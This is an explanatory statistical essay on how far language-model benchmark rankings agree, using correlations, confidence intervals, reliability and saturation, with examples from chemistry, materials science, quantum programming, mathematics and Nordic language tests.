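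The choice of metric does not always change the ranking. For the seven models in the original MatSci-NLP study, the rankings by accuracy and macro-F1 are nearly the same, with a τ_b of 0.81. The metric matters most when some models answer "yes" much more readily than others. The early chat models clearly differed in this way, and ten models that come from eight companies and had no training on the task could well differ too.

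How readily a model answers "yes" depends on the prompt. The small models in the original study learned the annotation rule from about 95 labelled sentences, 1% of the data for this task. A chat model without such training has only the prompt to go by. If Gu and colleagues asked only whether a sentence describes an experiment, a model that answered "no" to a suggestion for future work would lose a point for a sensible answer. If they included the full rule and some examples, the ranking would depend more on how carefully each model follows instructions.

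Song and colleagues varied the input in a similar way for the seven MatSci-NLP tasks together. When the input contained only a description of each task, the general-purpose model BERT scored slightly higher than MatSciBERT, which was trained on materials science papers (0.670 to 0.651 on micro-F1). When the input also contained an example of a correct answer, MatSciBERT led by 0.688 to 0.636. The results varied enough between runs that this reversal could be noise, but it suggests that a small change to the input might be enough to change the order of two models.

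The ten models' scores would show how meaningful their ranking on each benchmark is. If eight of the models scored between 91% and 93% on the fuel cell sentences, most of that ranking would depend on differences smaller than the disagreement between the two annotators. If the scores ranged from 40% to 94%, the ranking would be more stable, but it might mainly reflect how often each model answered "yes".

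The scores would also show whether one model had lowered the correlation by ranking near the top on one benchmark and at the bottom on the other because of an unusual problem, such as replies in the wrong format. The two coefficients give no sign of this, since ρ is not unusually low for its τ_b. A τ_b of 0.22 also implies a tie, which the scores would identify. The tie is probably on ChemBench, where 84 questions allow only 85 different totals and two models of similar ability can easily get the same one.

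## Could chance alone produce a weak correlation?

Chance can affect the correlation between two benchmarks through the choice of models and the choice of questions. Ten models are a small sample, and the benchmarks might have agreed better on a different ten. The 84 questions are also a small sample of what an expert could ask about materials science, so each model's score is partly luck. Reducing both sources of chance requires more models and more questions.

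*OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell biology benchmark with 6,077 items drawn from 1,080 papers, distinguishes uncertainty from the choice of papers from uncertainty due to the small number of models. It tested eleven models on both a multiple-choice and an open-answer version. Redrawing the papers at random shows how much the results depend on which papers the benchmark includes, but the correlation is still calculated from only eleven models.

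### Ten models

A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true correlations that are compatible with an observed one. The true correlation here is what we would find over a very large population of similar models. Because a correlation cannot go beyond 1, errors around it are lopsided, so statisticians first stretch the scale with a formula from Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

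A ρ of 0.31 becomes a z of 0.32. For Spearman's ρ, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)) as the standard error of z, the typical size of its chance error. For ten models, this is 0.39. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of −0.44 to 1.08 for z, which converts back to −0.41 to 0.79 for ρ.

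Gu and colleagues give their coefficients without intervals. The interval here is very wide, from a ρ of about −0.4 to about 0.8, so the two rankings could be moderately opposed, unrelated or in fairly strong agreement.

The interval matters for conclusions about the benchmarks in general. Someone choosing only among these ten models can ignore it, because the ten are then the whole population, but chance variation from the questions still matters in both cases.

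A significance test calculates how often two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one. By convention, a result is significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives a threshold for ρ of 0.648 with ten models, and a similar table from the University of Washington gives 0.450 with twenty. For Kendall's tau with ten models and no ties, the threshold is 0.51, so the benchmarks must order at least 34 of the 45 pairs of models the same way.

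The materials science benchmarks fall well short of that. Their τ_b of 0.22 implies a tie. One tied pair, 27 concordant pairs and 17 discordant pairs would give (27 − 17)/√(44 × 45) = 0.22. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a τ_b at least this far from zero 43% of the time.

With the same ρ of 0.31, the confidence interval would exclude zero only with at least 43 models. Even 43 is too few for planning a study, because if the true correlation were 0.31, about half of all samples of that size would show a lower one and miss the threshold. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Table of sample sizes required for tests* cites a rule for Pearson's r that 8/r² observations give at least an 80% chance of a significant result. For a correlation of 0.31, that is about 83 models.

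A small sample is less of a problem when the correlation is very high. In *OmniVCBench*, the multiple-choice and open-answer rankings of the eleven models had a ρ of 0.96, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.00. But *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own answers, found a ρ of 0.64 between its results and a general knowledge benchmark over eight models. The interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93, and the paper makes no claim from the correlation, although many researchers would call 0.64 good agreement.

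Another reason for caution is that Gu and colleagues looked for an explanation of the materials science result because their automatic test agreed poorly with ChemBench on that topic (ρ = 0.42). This was the lowest of eleven correlations, six for chemistry topics and five for healthcare topics, and the highest was 0.89. On Fisher's scale, the eleven values have a standard deviation of 0.35. Separate random samples of ten models would produce a standard deviation of about 0.42 even if the true correlation were 0.70 on every topic. The comparison is rough because the same ten models took all the tests, so their results should vary less from topic to topic than separate samples would. Still, one topic had to have the lowest correlation, and materials science may not need a special explanation.

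### Models from the same family

The formula for the interval assumes that the models are independent, which they are not. Two models from one company usually share much of their training data and many of their methods, so they tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. If one of them does unusually well on ChemBench and badly on MatSci-NLP, the other is likely to do the same, so it adds less information than an unrelated model would. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of models' knowledge in many languages, accounts for model families in its statistical analysis and warns that ignoring them makes confidence intervals too narrow.

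One remedy is a cluster bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws ten models at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. We calculate ρ for the new list, repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A cluster bootstrap draws whole families instead of single models, so related models enter or leave the sample together. The width of the interval then depends more on the number of families than on the number of models. Desai and colleagues used this method for their 53 models, which belong to 31 families.

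The same method works for any data that come in groups. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals by language models in 1,200 pairs. The pairs come from 200 groups, and all the pairs in a group share the same background literature. When the researchers redrew groups instead of pairs, the confidence intervals for the models' scores became 11% to 27% wider. The order of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 draws, so allowing for groups does not always change the conclusion.

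The ten models in the materials science comparison include two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, so they come from eight families. In the worst case, each pair would behave like a single model, and the interval would be the one for eight models, −0.52 to 0.84. The true interval probably lies between this one and the one for ten. A cluster bootstrap could not estimate it very precisely, because a resample of eight families contains only about five different ones on average.

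### Eighty-four questions

Suppose a model would correctly answer 70% of all the materials science questions that experts might write. Its score on n randomly chosen questions will vary around 70% by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n). For 84 questions, this is 5 percentage points, or about four questions. A second model with a true accuracy of 64% would score higher than the first about one time in five if chance affected the two scores independently.

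Desai and colleagues found such a case with MATH, a mathematics benchmark from which they used only 30 problems. Meta's Llama-2-70B and the much smaller Llama-2-7B tied at 10%, or three right answers each. In HELM, a large public collection of benchmark results, the larger model scored 26% and the smaller one 11%. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from the prompts, because HELM showed the models worked examples and Desai and colleagues did not. But with 30 problems, luck alone could easily have changed the larger model's score by two or three answers.

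Whether an error of 5 points is a lot depends on how far apart the models are. Reliability expresses this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between models. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 36, and the variance of the noise is 25. The reliability is then

36/(36 + 25) = 0.59.

A test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains. The square root of 0.59 is 0.77, so a second test that measured the same ability without error would be expected to correlate with this one at only 0.77. If the second test also had a reliability of 0.59, the limit would be 0.59.

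The table shows how the limit changes with the number of questions when the models average 70% accuracy and their true scores again have a standard deviation of 6 points.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Reliability | Highest correlation with an error-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 84 | 5.0 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 330 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

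The 6-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 84 questions, reliability would be 0.90 if the standard deviation were 15 points, but 0.26 if it were 3. The same benchmark can therefore be reliable for a mixed group of models but not for models with similar scores.

The 5-point figure is also inexact. It is too high in one respect, because some of the luck affects all the models alike. If the 84 questions happen to be unusually hard, every score falls and the ranking stays the same. The figure may be too low in another, because the calculation treats the questions as independent. When several questions share a fact or template, a model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the 84 questions provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Such clusters are plausible in ChemBench, since programs helped generate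 more than half of its questions.

In simulations with four models and 400 questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that a standard error that allows for clusters was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the simple one, depending on how the questions were clustered. With a factor of 1.4, the 5 points would become 7 and the reliability would fall from 0.59 to 0.42. Clusters can affect rankings on real benchmarks too. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' successes and failures were related across the items of well-known benchmarks. Reweighting the items to allow for this moved models by up to five places out of 14.

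### Correcting for noise

In his 1904 paper on rank correlation, Spearman also showed how to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement noise. Noise in either test lowers the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation, and his correction reverses it:

r_true = r_observed / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

The choice of items probably adds little noise to MatSci-NLP scores. At an accuracy of 91%, the standard error on 9,466 sentences is 0.3 points, which would matter only if the ten models' scores were within about a point of each other. If we treat MatSci-NLP as free of noise and assume a reliability of 0.59 for ChemBench's questions, the corrected correlation is 0.31/√0.59 = 0.40.

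The short test explains some of the weakness of the correlation, but not most of it. Noise in the questions could have reduced a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.31 only if ChemBench's reliability were 0.15 and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. So small a spread is hard to believe in a group that includes both GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

Other results in the same paper also suggest that ChemBench's rankings do not come only from luck in which questions were included. SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, correlated negatively with all six chemistry sections of ChemBench (−0.31 to −0.78), while GPQA Diamond correlated positively with all six. Because each section has its own questions, luck in the questions would not push all six correlations in the same direction. An unusual selection of models could, because the same ten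 took every test, and so could some systematic difference between the tests.

The correction depends on estimates of reliability, and if those are too low, the corrected correlation is too high. It can even exceed 1, the maximum possible correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 1.10. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between psychological scales in people and in language models, ran into both problems. It limited corrected values to between −1 and 1, and it warns that reliabilities that were too low had inflated the human correlations.

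Spearman's formula also assumes that the noise in one test is unrelated to the noise in the other. If a model loses points on both tests because the scoring program cannot read its answers, this shared error can raise the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

The formula is exact only for Pearson's r. Noise in a score changes a model's rank a lot if its rivals' scores are close and not at all if they are far away, so no single factor describes the effect on ranks. The approximation is very good for a large population with normally distributed scores, where converting the ρ of 0.31 to r, correcting it and converting it back also gives 0.40. It is less reliable for ten models with a tie, so the second decimal means little.

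The correction also doesn't make the result more certain, because dividing the limits of the interval by the same factor widens it to between −0.54 and 1.03. A scientist who chooses a model from the published ranking has to use the noisy ranking, so the uncorrected 0.31 is the relevant figure for that choice.

### How well does a benchmark agree with itself?

A split-half check estimates a benchmark's reliability from the data. The tester divides the items at random into two halves, scores every model on each half and correlates the two sets of scores. A single division could be unrepresentative, so the tester repeats this many times and averages the correlations. Both halves have the same authors, format and subject, so any disagreement between them is due to noise or to the particular items in each half.

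Because each half is only half as long as the benchmark, it is noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full test from r, the correlation between the halves:

reliability = 2r/(1 + r).

With the assumptions used above, two halves of 42 ChemBench questions would correlate at only 0.42, and the formula then gives a reliability of 0.59 for all 84. A correlation of 0.31 with a different benchmark looks much less remarkable next to 0.42 between two halves of the same one. The highest correlation we could expect between two benchmarks is the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

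*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applied the method to real data on language models, splitting repeated attempts instead of items. The researchers added irrelevant text to questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed on each question, using 20 attempts with the extra text and 20 without. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the average was 0.50. After correction with the Spearman–Brown formula, reliability on MMLU-Pro was at least 0.75 for all eight models. With this much noise, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models' results would appear as 0.22 or a little more.

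*FrontierMat* adapts the check to rankings by splitting its 330 problems into random halves 2,000 times, ranking five models on each half and averaging Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The average directly measures how well the two halves agree on the ranking, but the Spearman–Brown formula cannot convert it exactly into a value for the full test because the formula applies to Pearson's r. Gu and colleagues could run the same check on ChemBench's 84 questions without retesting any models if they kept the models' answers to each question.

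### When the scores run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. The standard error shrinks near the top, to 0.9 points at 95% accuracy on 650 questions, but the true differences between models usually shrink faster. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of half a point, reliability would be about 0.25, and the ranking would be mostly noise. It would then correlate weakly with a ranking from any other benchmark, even one that measured the same ability.

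*FrontierMat* compares the official release of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a version that the researchers trained further on materials science. On MaScQA, a set of 650 questions from a graduate entrance examination, the two models scored 94.8% and 94.9%, a difference of about one answer. On the researchers' own benchmark, they scored 36.7% and 55.4%, a gap of 18.7 points.

The researchers designed the extra training around weaknesses their benchmark had revealed, so a large gap on that benchmark is not surprising, even though they kept its problems out of the training data. But the adapted model also gained 14.0 points on MatSciBench and 8.6 on MSQA, a test based on materials science papers. So the two models do differ in how well they answer materials science questions, and MaScQA is too easy to detect the difference.

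Other researchers screen for saturation before they compare rankings. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. This removed four of their 56 benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined published scores on 158 benchmarks and counted the pairs of models that were more than 2% of the observed range apart. On Humanity's Last Exam, 91% of pairs met this condition, compared with 62% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that most models now solve. But the threshold does not depend on the number of questions, so two models can pass it on a short benchmark and still differ only by luck.

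The ranking on a difficult benchmark can also be uncertain. On *FrontierMat*, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scored highest of the five general-purpose models in the ranking analysis, with 53.7% (95% interval 48.9% to 58.4%). GPT-6-Sol followed with 51.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 47.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 47.3% and GLM-5.3 with 45.0%. Across 10,000 random samples of 330 problems, drawn with replacement from the original 330, GPT-6-Astra came first in 97%, and the two GPT-6 models were ahead of the other three in 94%.

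They call the ranking stable, which is fair for the top two but less so for the rest. DeepSeek leads Claude by about one problem, and Claude does not differ significantly from either DeepSeek or GLM. Even GPT-6-Astra's lead over GPT-6-Sol is not significant at the usual 5% level, although it keeps first place in 97% of draws. Losing first place in the other 3% corresponds to a two-sided probability of roughly 6%.

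The benchmark is also effectively shorter than 330 problems. In a related analysis, all six models got the same score on 153 of them, often because none could solve the problem. Only the other 177 can affect how those models rank.

### Few models and few questions together

Noise in the questions lowers the expected correlation, and with few models, the observed correlation can fall far from that value. Suppose ChemBench and MatSci-NLP measured nearly the same ability, with a true correlation of 0.8. If ChemBench's reliability is 0.59 and MatSci-NLP has no noise, the expected correlation is 0.61. By Bonett and Wright's formula, about one in six samples of ten models would then show a ρ of 0.31 or less.

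If the two benchmarks had nothing in common, about one sample in five would still show a ρ of 0.31 or more. The observed correlation is therefore about as surprising for two nearly equivalent tests as for two unrelated ones. It fits best with something in between, but these numbers alone can't rule out either possibility.

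## How well do benchmarks agree within other fields?

A ρ of 0.31 is hard to judge without figures from other fields. If pairs of benchmarks in other subjects usually agreed at 0.9, the low correlation in materials science would need a special explanation. In published comparisons from chemistry, health, programming, mathematics and general knowledge, correlations range from clearly negative to almost perfect. Much of that spread seems to come from which models the researchers compared.

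### The choice of models and reference benchmark

Researchers often use rank correlation to validate a new benchmark. They treat a high correlation with an established benchmark as evidence that the new one works, and a low correlation as evidence that it tests something new, so almost any result can look like a success. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined this practice using results from more than 50 benchmarks up to January 2024. They found that choices papers rarely explained could greatly change the reported agreement.

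One such choice is the reference benchmark. AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, agreed closely with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. AlpacaEval 2's agreement with MT-Bench, another general test of chatbots, was mediocre. Kendall's τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench also varied with the choice of models, from about 0.65 to 0.99.

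Benchmarks also agreed less on groups of models with neighbouring ranks than on randomly chosen groups of the same size, and the difference was larger for smaller groups. Two benchmarks can therefore agree well over a wide range of models but poorly on the best few. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models from the whole range of ability and reporting agreement separately for narrower groups. The materials science comparison has ten models, but none of them are small.

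On the Hinduism questions, top models fell nearly to the bottom when the format changed, but Diddee and colleagues tested eight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. A group that also included much larger models would probably have shown fewer reversals.

### Chemistry and health

Gu and colleagues ran their ten models on eleven expert-made tests: six sections of ChemBench and five health sections of MMLU-Pro. They compared each test's ranking of the models with the rankings from five existing benchmarks and from SciCustom's automatically assembled tests. The table shows Spearman's ρ for SciCustom and three of the existing benchmarks.

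| Expert-made test | Questions | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro (chemistry part) | MedQA | SciCustom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical chemistry | 152 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 92 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Materials science | 84 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Organic chemistry | 429 | 0.72 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.89 |
| Physical chemistry | 165 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
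| Technical chemistry | 40 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Virology | 46 | −0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Human aging | 86 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Medical genetics | 54 | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Anatomy | 79 | 0.48 | −0.15 | −0.19 | 0.62 |
| Nutrition | 179 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The chemistry part of MMLU-Pro has an average rank correlation of only 0.15 with the six sections of ChemBench, although both test chemistry. The highest correlation for an existing benchmark is 0.72, which GPQA Diamond has with organic chemistry and MedQA has with technical chemistry. The first seems reasonable, but it is hard to see why medical exams should predict knowledge of industrial processes so well.

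Ten models are too few to support such fine comparisons. GPQA Diamond's rank correlation is 0.61 with analytical chemistry and 0.03 with technical chemistry, but by Bonett and Wright's formula the 95% confidence intervals are −0.10 to 0.91 and −0.61 to 0.65. These overlap so much that GPQA Diamond's ranking may not agree better with one branch than with the other.

Comparing five existing benchmarks with eleven tests gives 55 coefficients. Even if no pair had anything in common, about three would pass the usual significance threshold for ten models (0.648 in either direction) by chance. Five pass it, and three of those are negative correlations with SimpleQA. A standard correction for 55 comparisons raises the threshold to about 0.9, which none of the coefficients reaches. The coefficients are also not independent. If a scoring program misread one model's answers on MedQA, the error would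 affect all eleven coefficients in that column.

Averages over many tests are somewhat more reliable. SciCustom's rank correlation with the expert-made tests averages 0.66 over all eleven, compared with 0.32 for MedQA, 0.24 for GPQA Diamond and 0.17 for the chemistry part of MMLU-Pro. It agreed with the expert-made test better than any existing benchmark did on ten of the eleven topics, and it ranked the same model first as the expert-made test did on eight.

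Noise in the 40 technical chemistry questions would tend to lower both SciCustom's correlation and GPQA Diamond's. Since SciCustom's is 0.86, the ranking from those questions probably contains real information, and the shortness of the test is probably not the main reason GPQA Diamond's is only 0.03.

Two tests with the same topic and format can still rank models differently. Gu and colleagues had GPT-5 write multiple-choice questions from the same descriptions of the chemistry topics, and the resulting rankings correlated only weakly or not at all with those from the expert-made tests (ρ from −0.11 to 0.38). For the health topics, they also tried taking the first 100 relevant questions from SciCustom's sorted list, instead of selecting from a longer stretch of it. This lowered ρ from a range of 0.42 to 0.78 to a range of 0.16 to 0.34. Gu and colleagues suspect that the questions closest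 to a topic test textbook facts that nearly every model knows, and so do little to distinguish the models.

Medical benchmarks can agree much more closely than the benchmarks in this table. Across 25 models, MedGUIDE and a medical knowledge test had a ρ of 0.85.

### Programming

Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, tested 15 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on programming for quantum computers. They used five benchmarks with 530 tasks in total. Four of these check a program by running it: QiskitHumanEval-Standard and QiskitHumanEval-Hard, with 151 tasks each, and two versions of QuanBench, with 117 and 44 tasks. A language model judged the programs for the fifth, QCoder, which has 67 tasks.

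Among the four benchmarks that run the code, ρ was between 0.78 and 0.89 for every pair except QiskitHumanEval-Standard and QuanBench-44, where it was 0.59. The weakest agreement was between QiskitHumanEval-Standard and QCoder (ρ = 0.54, τ_b = 0.37, 13 models).

Nearly all of the 0.54 correlation comes from the gap between four strong models and the other nine. The four scored at least 22% on QCoder, while the nine scored between 2.4% and 9.3%. Among those nine, ρ between the two rankings is −0.09, although their scores on QiskitHumanEval-Standard range from 6% to 67%. QCoder is too hard for the weaker models, so its scores don't distinguish them well.

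Test conditions on QCoder also differed between models. Seefried and colleagues used one version of the judge in March and a newer one in September, and the newer version graded all of the top five models. Quantum RAG, a system that looks up reference material before writing code, ranked fifth on QCoder but only tenth of the 13 on QiskitHumanEval-Standard. GPT-5, tested in March with a tight limit on output length, returned nothing in 63% of its attempts.

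High agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark works, either, because a defective benchmark can still produce a plausible ranking. Seefried and colleagues inspected QuanBench's current scorer and found that it never runs the unit tests for the 117-task version, QuanBench-117, so incorrect code can pass. They could not establish that this version of the scorer had produced every saved result. Even so, QuanBench-117 had a ρ of 0.89 with QiskitHumanEval-Standard, the highest in the study. The two rankings probably agree because code that crashes still fails, and stronger models write less of it.

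A scoring defect can also distort a ranking. Seefried and colleagues found that the scorer for 17 graph-partitioning tasks in their new benchmark, QuantumBenchEval, required a value in a form the prompts never specified. When they removed this check and rescored the same answers, GPT-6 Astra rose from 1.2% to 92.9%, and from last to first among the five strongest models.

GSO and SWE-fficiency both test how well AI agents make existing software run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) covers eight submissions that appear on both. The two rankings had a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.45 and disagreed about which submission was better in 9 of the 28 pairs. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent reaches a reference level of speed. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, so a few poor results can lower an agent's score sharply.

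Applying GSO's scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results raised ρ to 0.76, while applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the available GSO results lowered it to 0.24. The choice of rule affects the correlation, but using the same rule on both benchmarks did not reliably make their rankings agree.

### Mathematics and reasoning

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 benchmarks in three groups of five, using eleven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In mathematics, the reported Kendall's τ between pairs of benchmarks ranges from 0.62 to 0.99. The highest value is for OlympiadBench and OmniMath, which both contain olympiad-level problems. The lowest is for AIME 2024 and AMC, two American school competitions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and three of the eleven models solved exactly five, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

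The five reasoning benchmarks had a τ of 0.56 to 0.85. The third group, which Qian and colleagues call "knowledge and understanding", had 0.43 to 0.80. It mixes factual questions with tests of following instructions and of emotional intelligence, so weaker agreement is to be expected. The sample of models adds a lot of uncertainty here too. MMLU-Pro's average τ with the other four benchmarks was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.85.

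These coefficients do not quite match the model scores that Qian and colleagues publish alongside them. By those scores, the eleven models rank in the same order on SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge, except for one swap between neighbours, which gives a τ of 0.96 rather than the reported 0.69. Calculated from the scores, τ runs from 0.67 to 0.96 in the knowledge group, from 0.64 to 0.82 in reasoning and from 0.50 to 0.99 in mathematics. The reason for the difference is unclear, but both sets of coefficients show fairly strong agreement in all three groups.

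Leaving out the weaker models lowers agreement among the reasoning benchmarks much more than among the mathematics benchmarks. The ten pairs of reasoning benchmarks have an average τ of 0.75 over all eleven models, but only 0.20 over the five models with the best average reasoning scores. For the five mathematics benchmarks, the average τ is 0.73 over all eleven models and 0.69 over the best five.

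This is probably because the top models' scores are closer together in reasoning than in mathematics. In reasoning, the best five models average between 78.3% and 81.7%, so small differences decide their order. In mathematics, the best five average between 42.8% and 63.5%. Five models is a very small sample, and the averages would change with a different five. Still, the contrast suggests that rankings of strong models can agree across benchmarks if the benchmarks are hard enough to separate the models.

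### Local tests and translated questions

The comparison with the most models, by Thellmann and colleagues, included 29, ranging from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters. They took seven tests written in Nordic and Baltic countries and compared each with a machine translation of MMLU into the same language. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the translated versions had about 2,800 questions each.

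| Local test | Questions | τ_b (95% interval) | Variance explained by size and reading | After adding translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish entrance and licensing examinations) | 545 | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.96) | 85.6% | 98.4% |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school examinations) | 1,614 | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.96) | 95.4% | 97.9% |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian part (examinations) | 534 | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.93) | 89.0% | 96.5% |
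| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes) | 3,600 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.92) | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 0.82 (0.73 to 0.90) | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| INCLUDE, Estonian part (examinations) | 224 | 0.72 (0.58 to 0.83) | 81.8% | 87.7% |
| SwedishFacts (people and events in Sweden) | 1,292 | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.74) | 35.3% | 38.8% |

Six of the seven values of τ_b are above 0.7, but this may be partly because a large model will usually beat a tiny one on almost any test. To check whether the translated questions add any information, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each model's score on the local test from the model's size and its score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in the same language. Then they added the translated MMLU score and measured how much the prediction improved. The last two columns of the table show the share of the variation in local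 test scores that each prediction explains.

The analysis was repeated 17 times, leaving out a different model family each time, to check that no single developer's models were responsible for a result. The translated score's contribution remained significant whichever family was left out for four tests: Skolprov, Exam-ET, the Lithuanian examinations and NRK-Quiz. For the Danish tests and the Estonian part of INCLUDE, it was significant with all 29 models but not after some families were removed. For SwedishFacts, it was not significant even with all 29 models.

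The Danish tests show that a high rank correlation can be weak evidence that two tests measure the same knowledge. Their τ_b of 0.82 is not far below Skolprov's 0.89, but model size and reading ability already explain 95.1% of the variation in the Danish scores, and translated MMLU adds only 0.9 percentage points. If we remove what size and reading ability predict from both sets of scores, the remaining correlation with translated MMLU is 0.94 for Skolprov and 0.43 for the Danish tests. The lower Danish figure makes sense because about 95% of the Danish questions depend on local or cultural knowledge, which an American test hardly covers.

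Most of the NRK-Quiz questions also depend on local knowledge, yet translated MMLU still helped to predict the scores, so local content alone doesn't determine the result. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven tests on which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Its weak agreement could come from the Swedish content, the format or both, and the study has no other open-answer test to separate the two.

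The Estonian and Lithuanian parts of INCLUDE come from the same collection of exam questions, but the Estonian part has fewer than half as many questions and a lower τ_b. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that having fewer questions may partly explain the lower τ_b.

### Where agreement is strong and where it is weak

The table gives the comparisons as Kendall's τ. Values marked ≈ were converted from ρ using formulas that assume normally distributed scores.

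| Comparison | Source | Models | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro's chemistry part with six ChemBench sections | Gu and colleagues | 10, all large | −0.49 to 0.43 |
| MedQA with five health tests | Gu and colleagues | 10, all large | −0.10 to 0.42 |
| GPQA Diamond with six ChemBench sections | Gu and colleagues | 10, all large | −0.05 to 0.42 |
| ChemBench's materials questions with MatSci-NLP | Gu and colleagues | 10, all large | 0.22 |
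| GSO with SWE-fficiency | *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* | 8 coding agents | 0.36 |
| QiskitHumanEval-Standard with QCoder | Seefried and colleagues | 13, small to very large | 0.37 |
| Four quantum programming benchmarks that run the code | Seefried and colleagues | 13 to 15, small to very large | ≈0.42 to ≈0.71 |
| Five knowledge and understanding benchmarks | Qian and colleagues | 11, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 0.43 to 0.80 |
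| Five reasoning benchmarks | Qian and colleagues | 11, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 0.56 to 0.85 |
| Five mathematics benchmarks | Qian and colleagues | 11, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| SwedishFacts with translated MMLU | Thellmann and colleagues | 29, 0.4 to 123 billion parameters | 0.51 |
| Six other local tests with translated MMLU | Thellmann and colleagues | 29, 0.4 to 123 billion parameters | 0.72 to 0.89 |

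Every τ above 0.5 comes from a group that includes both small and large models, while τ among large models alone never exceeds 0.43. The studies also differ in other ways. Gu and colleagues, for example, used some of the shortest tests as well as the narrowest range of models. But the same pattern appears when only the models change, both in the reasoning benchmarks and in Chatbot Arena and the other benchmarks that Perlitz and colleagues examined.

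The range of models does not fully explain how well benchmarks agree. SwedishFacts and QCoder agreed only moderately with other benchmarks even over a wide range, while the mathematics benchmarks agreed well about the best five models. The negative correlations in chemistry are also lower than a narrow range alone would normally produce.

The reasoning benchmarks are probably the most useful comparison for materials science. Their average τ of 0.20 for five strong models is close to the τ of 0.22 between ChemBench's materials questions and MatSci-NLP. A τ of 0.22 would be very unusual across 29 models of all sizes, but it is not unusual across ten large models.

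## Why do benchmarks on different subjects often agree just as well?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, even when the subjects have little in common. This common factor, called general ability, can make two chemistry benchmarks rank models alike even if neither measures chemistry very well. A correlation between two benchmarks in one field therefore means little until we compare it with correlations between benchmarks in different fields.

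Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted 17 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", then calculated Spearman's ρ for every pair, using the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's method note reverses the two figures, but its main text supports this version.) The gap is only 0.11, and it is a rough estimate because some pairs have as few as five models in common and "other" is not a subject.

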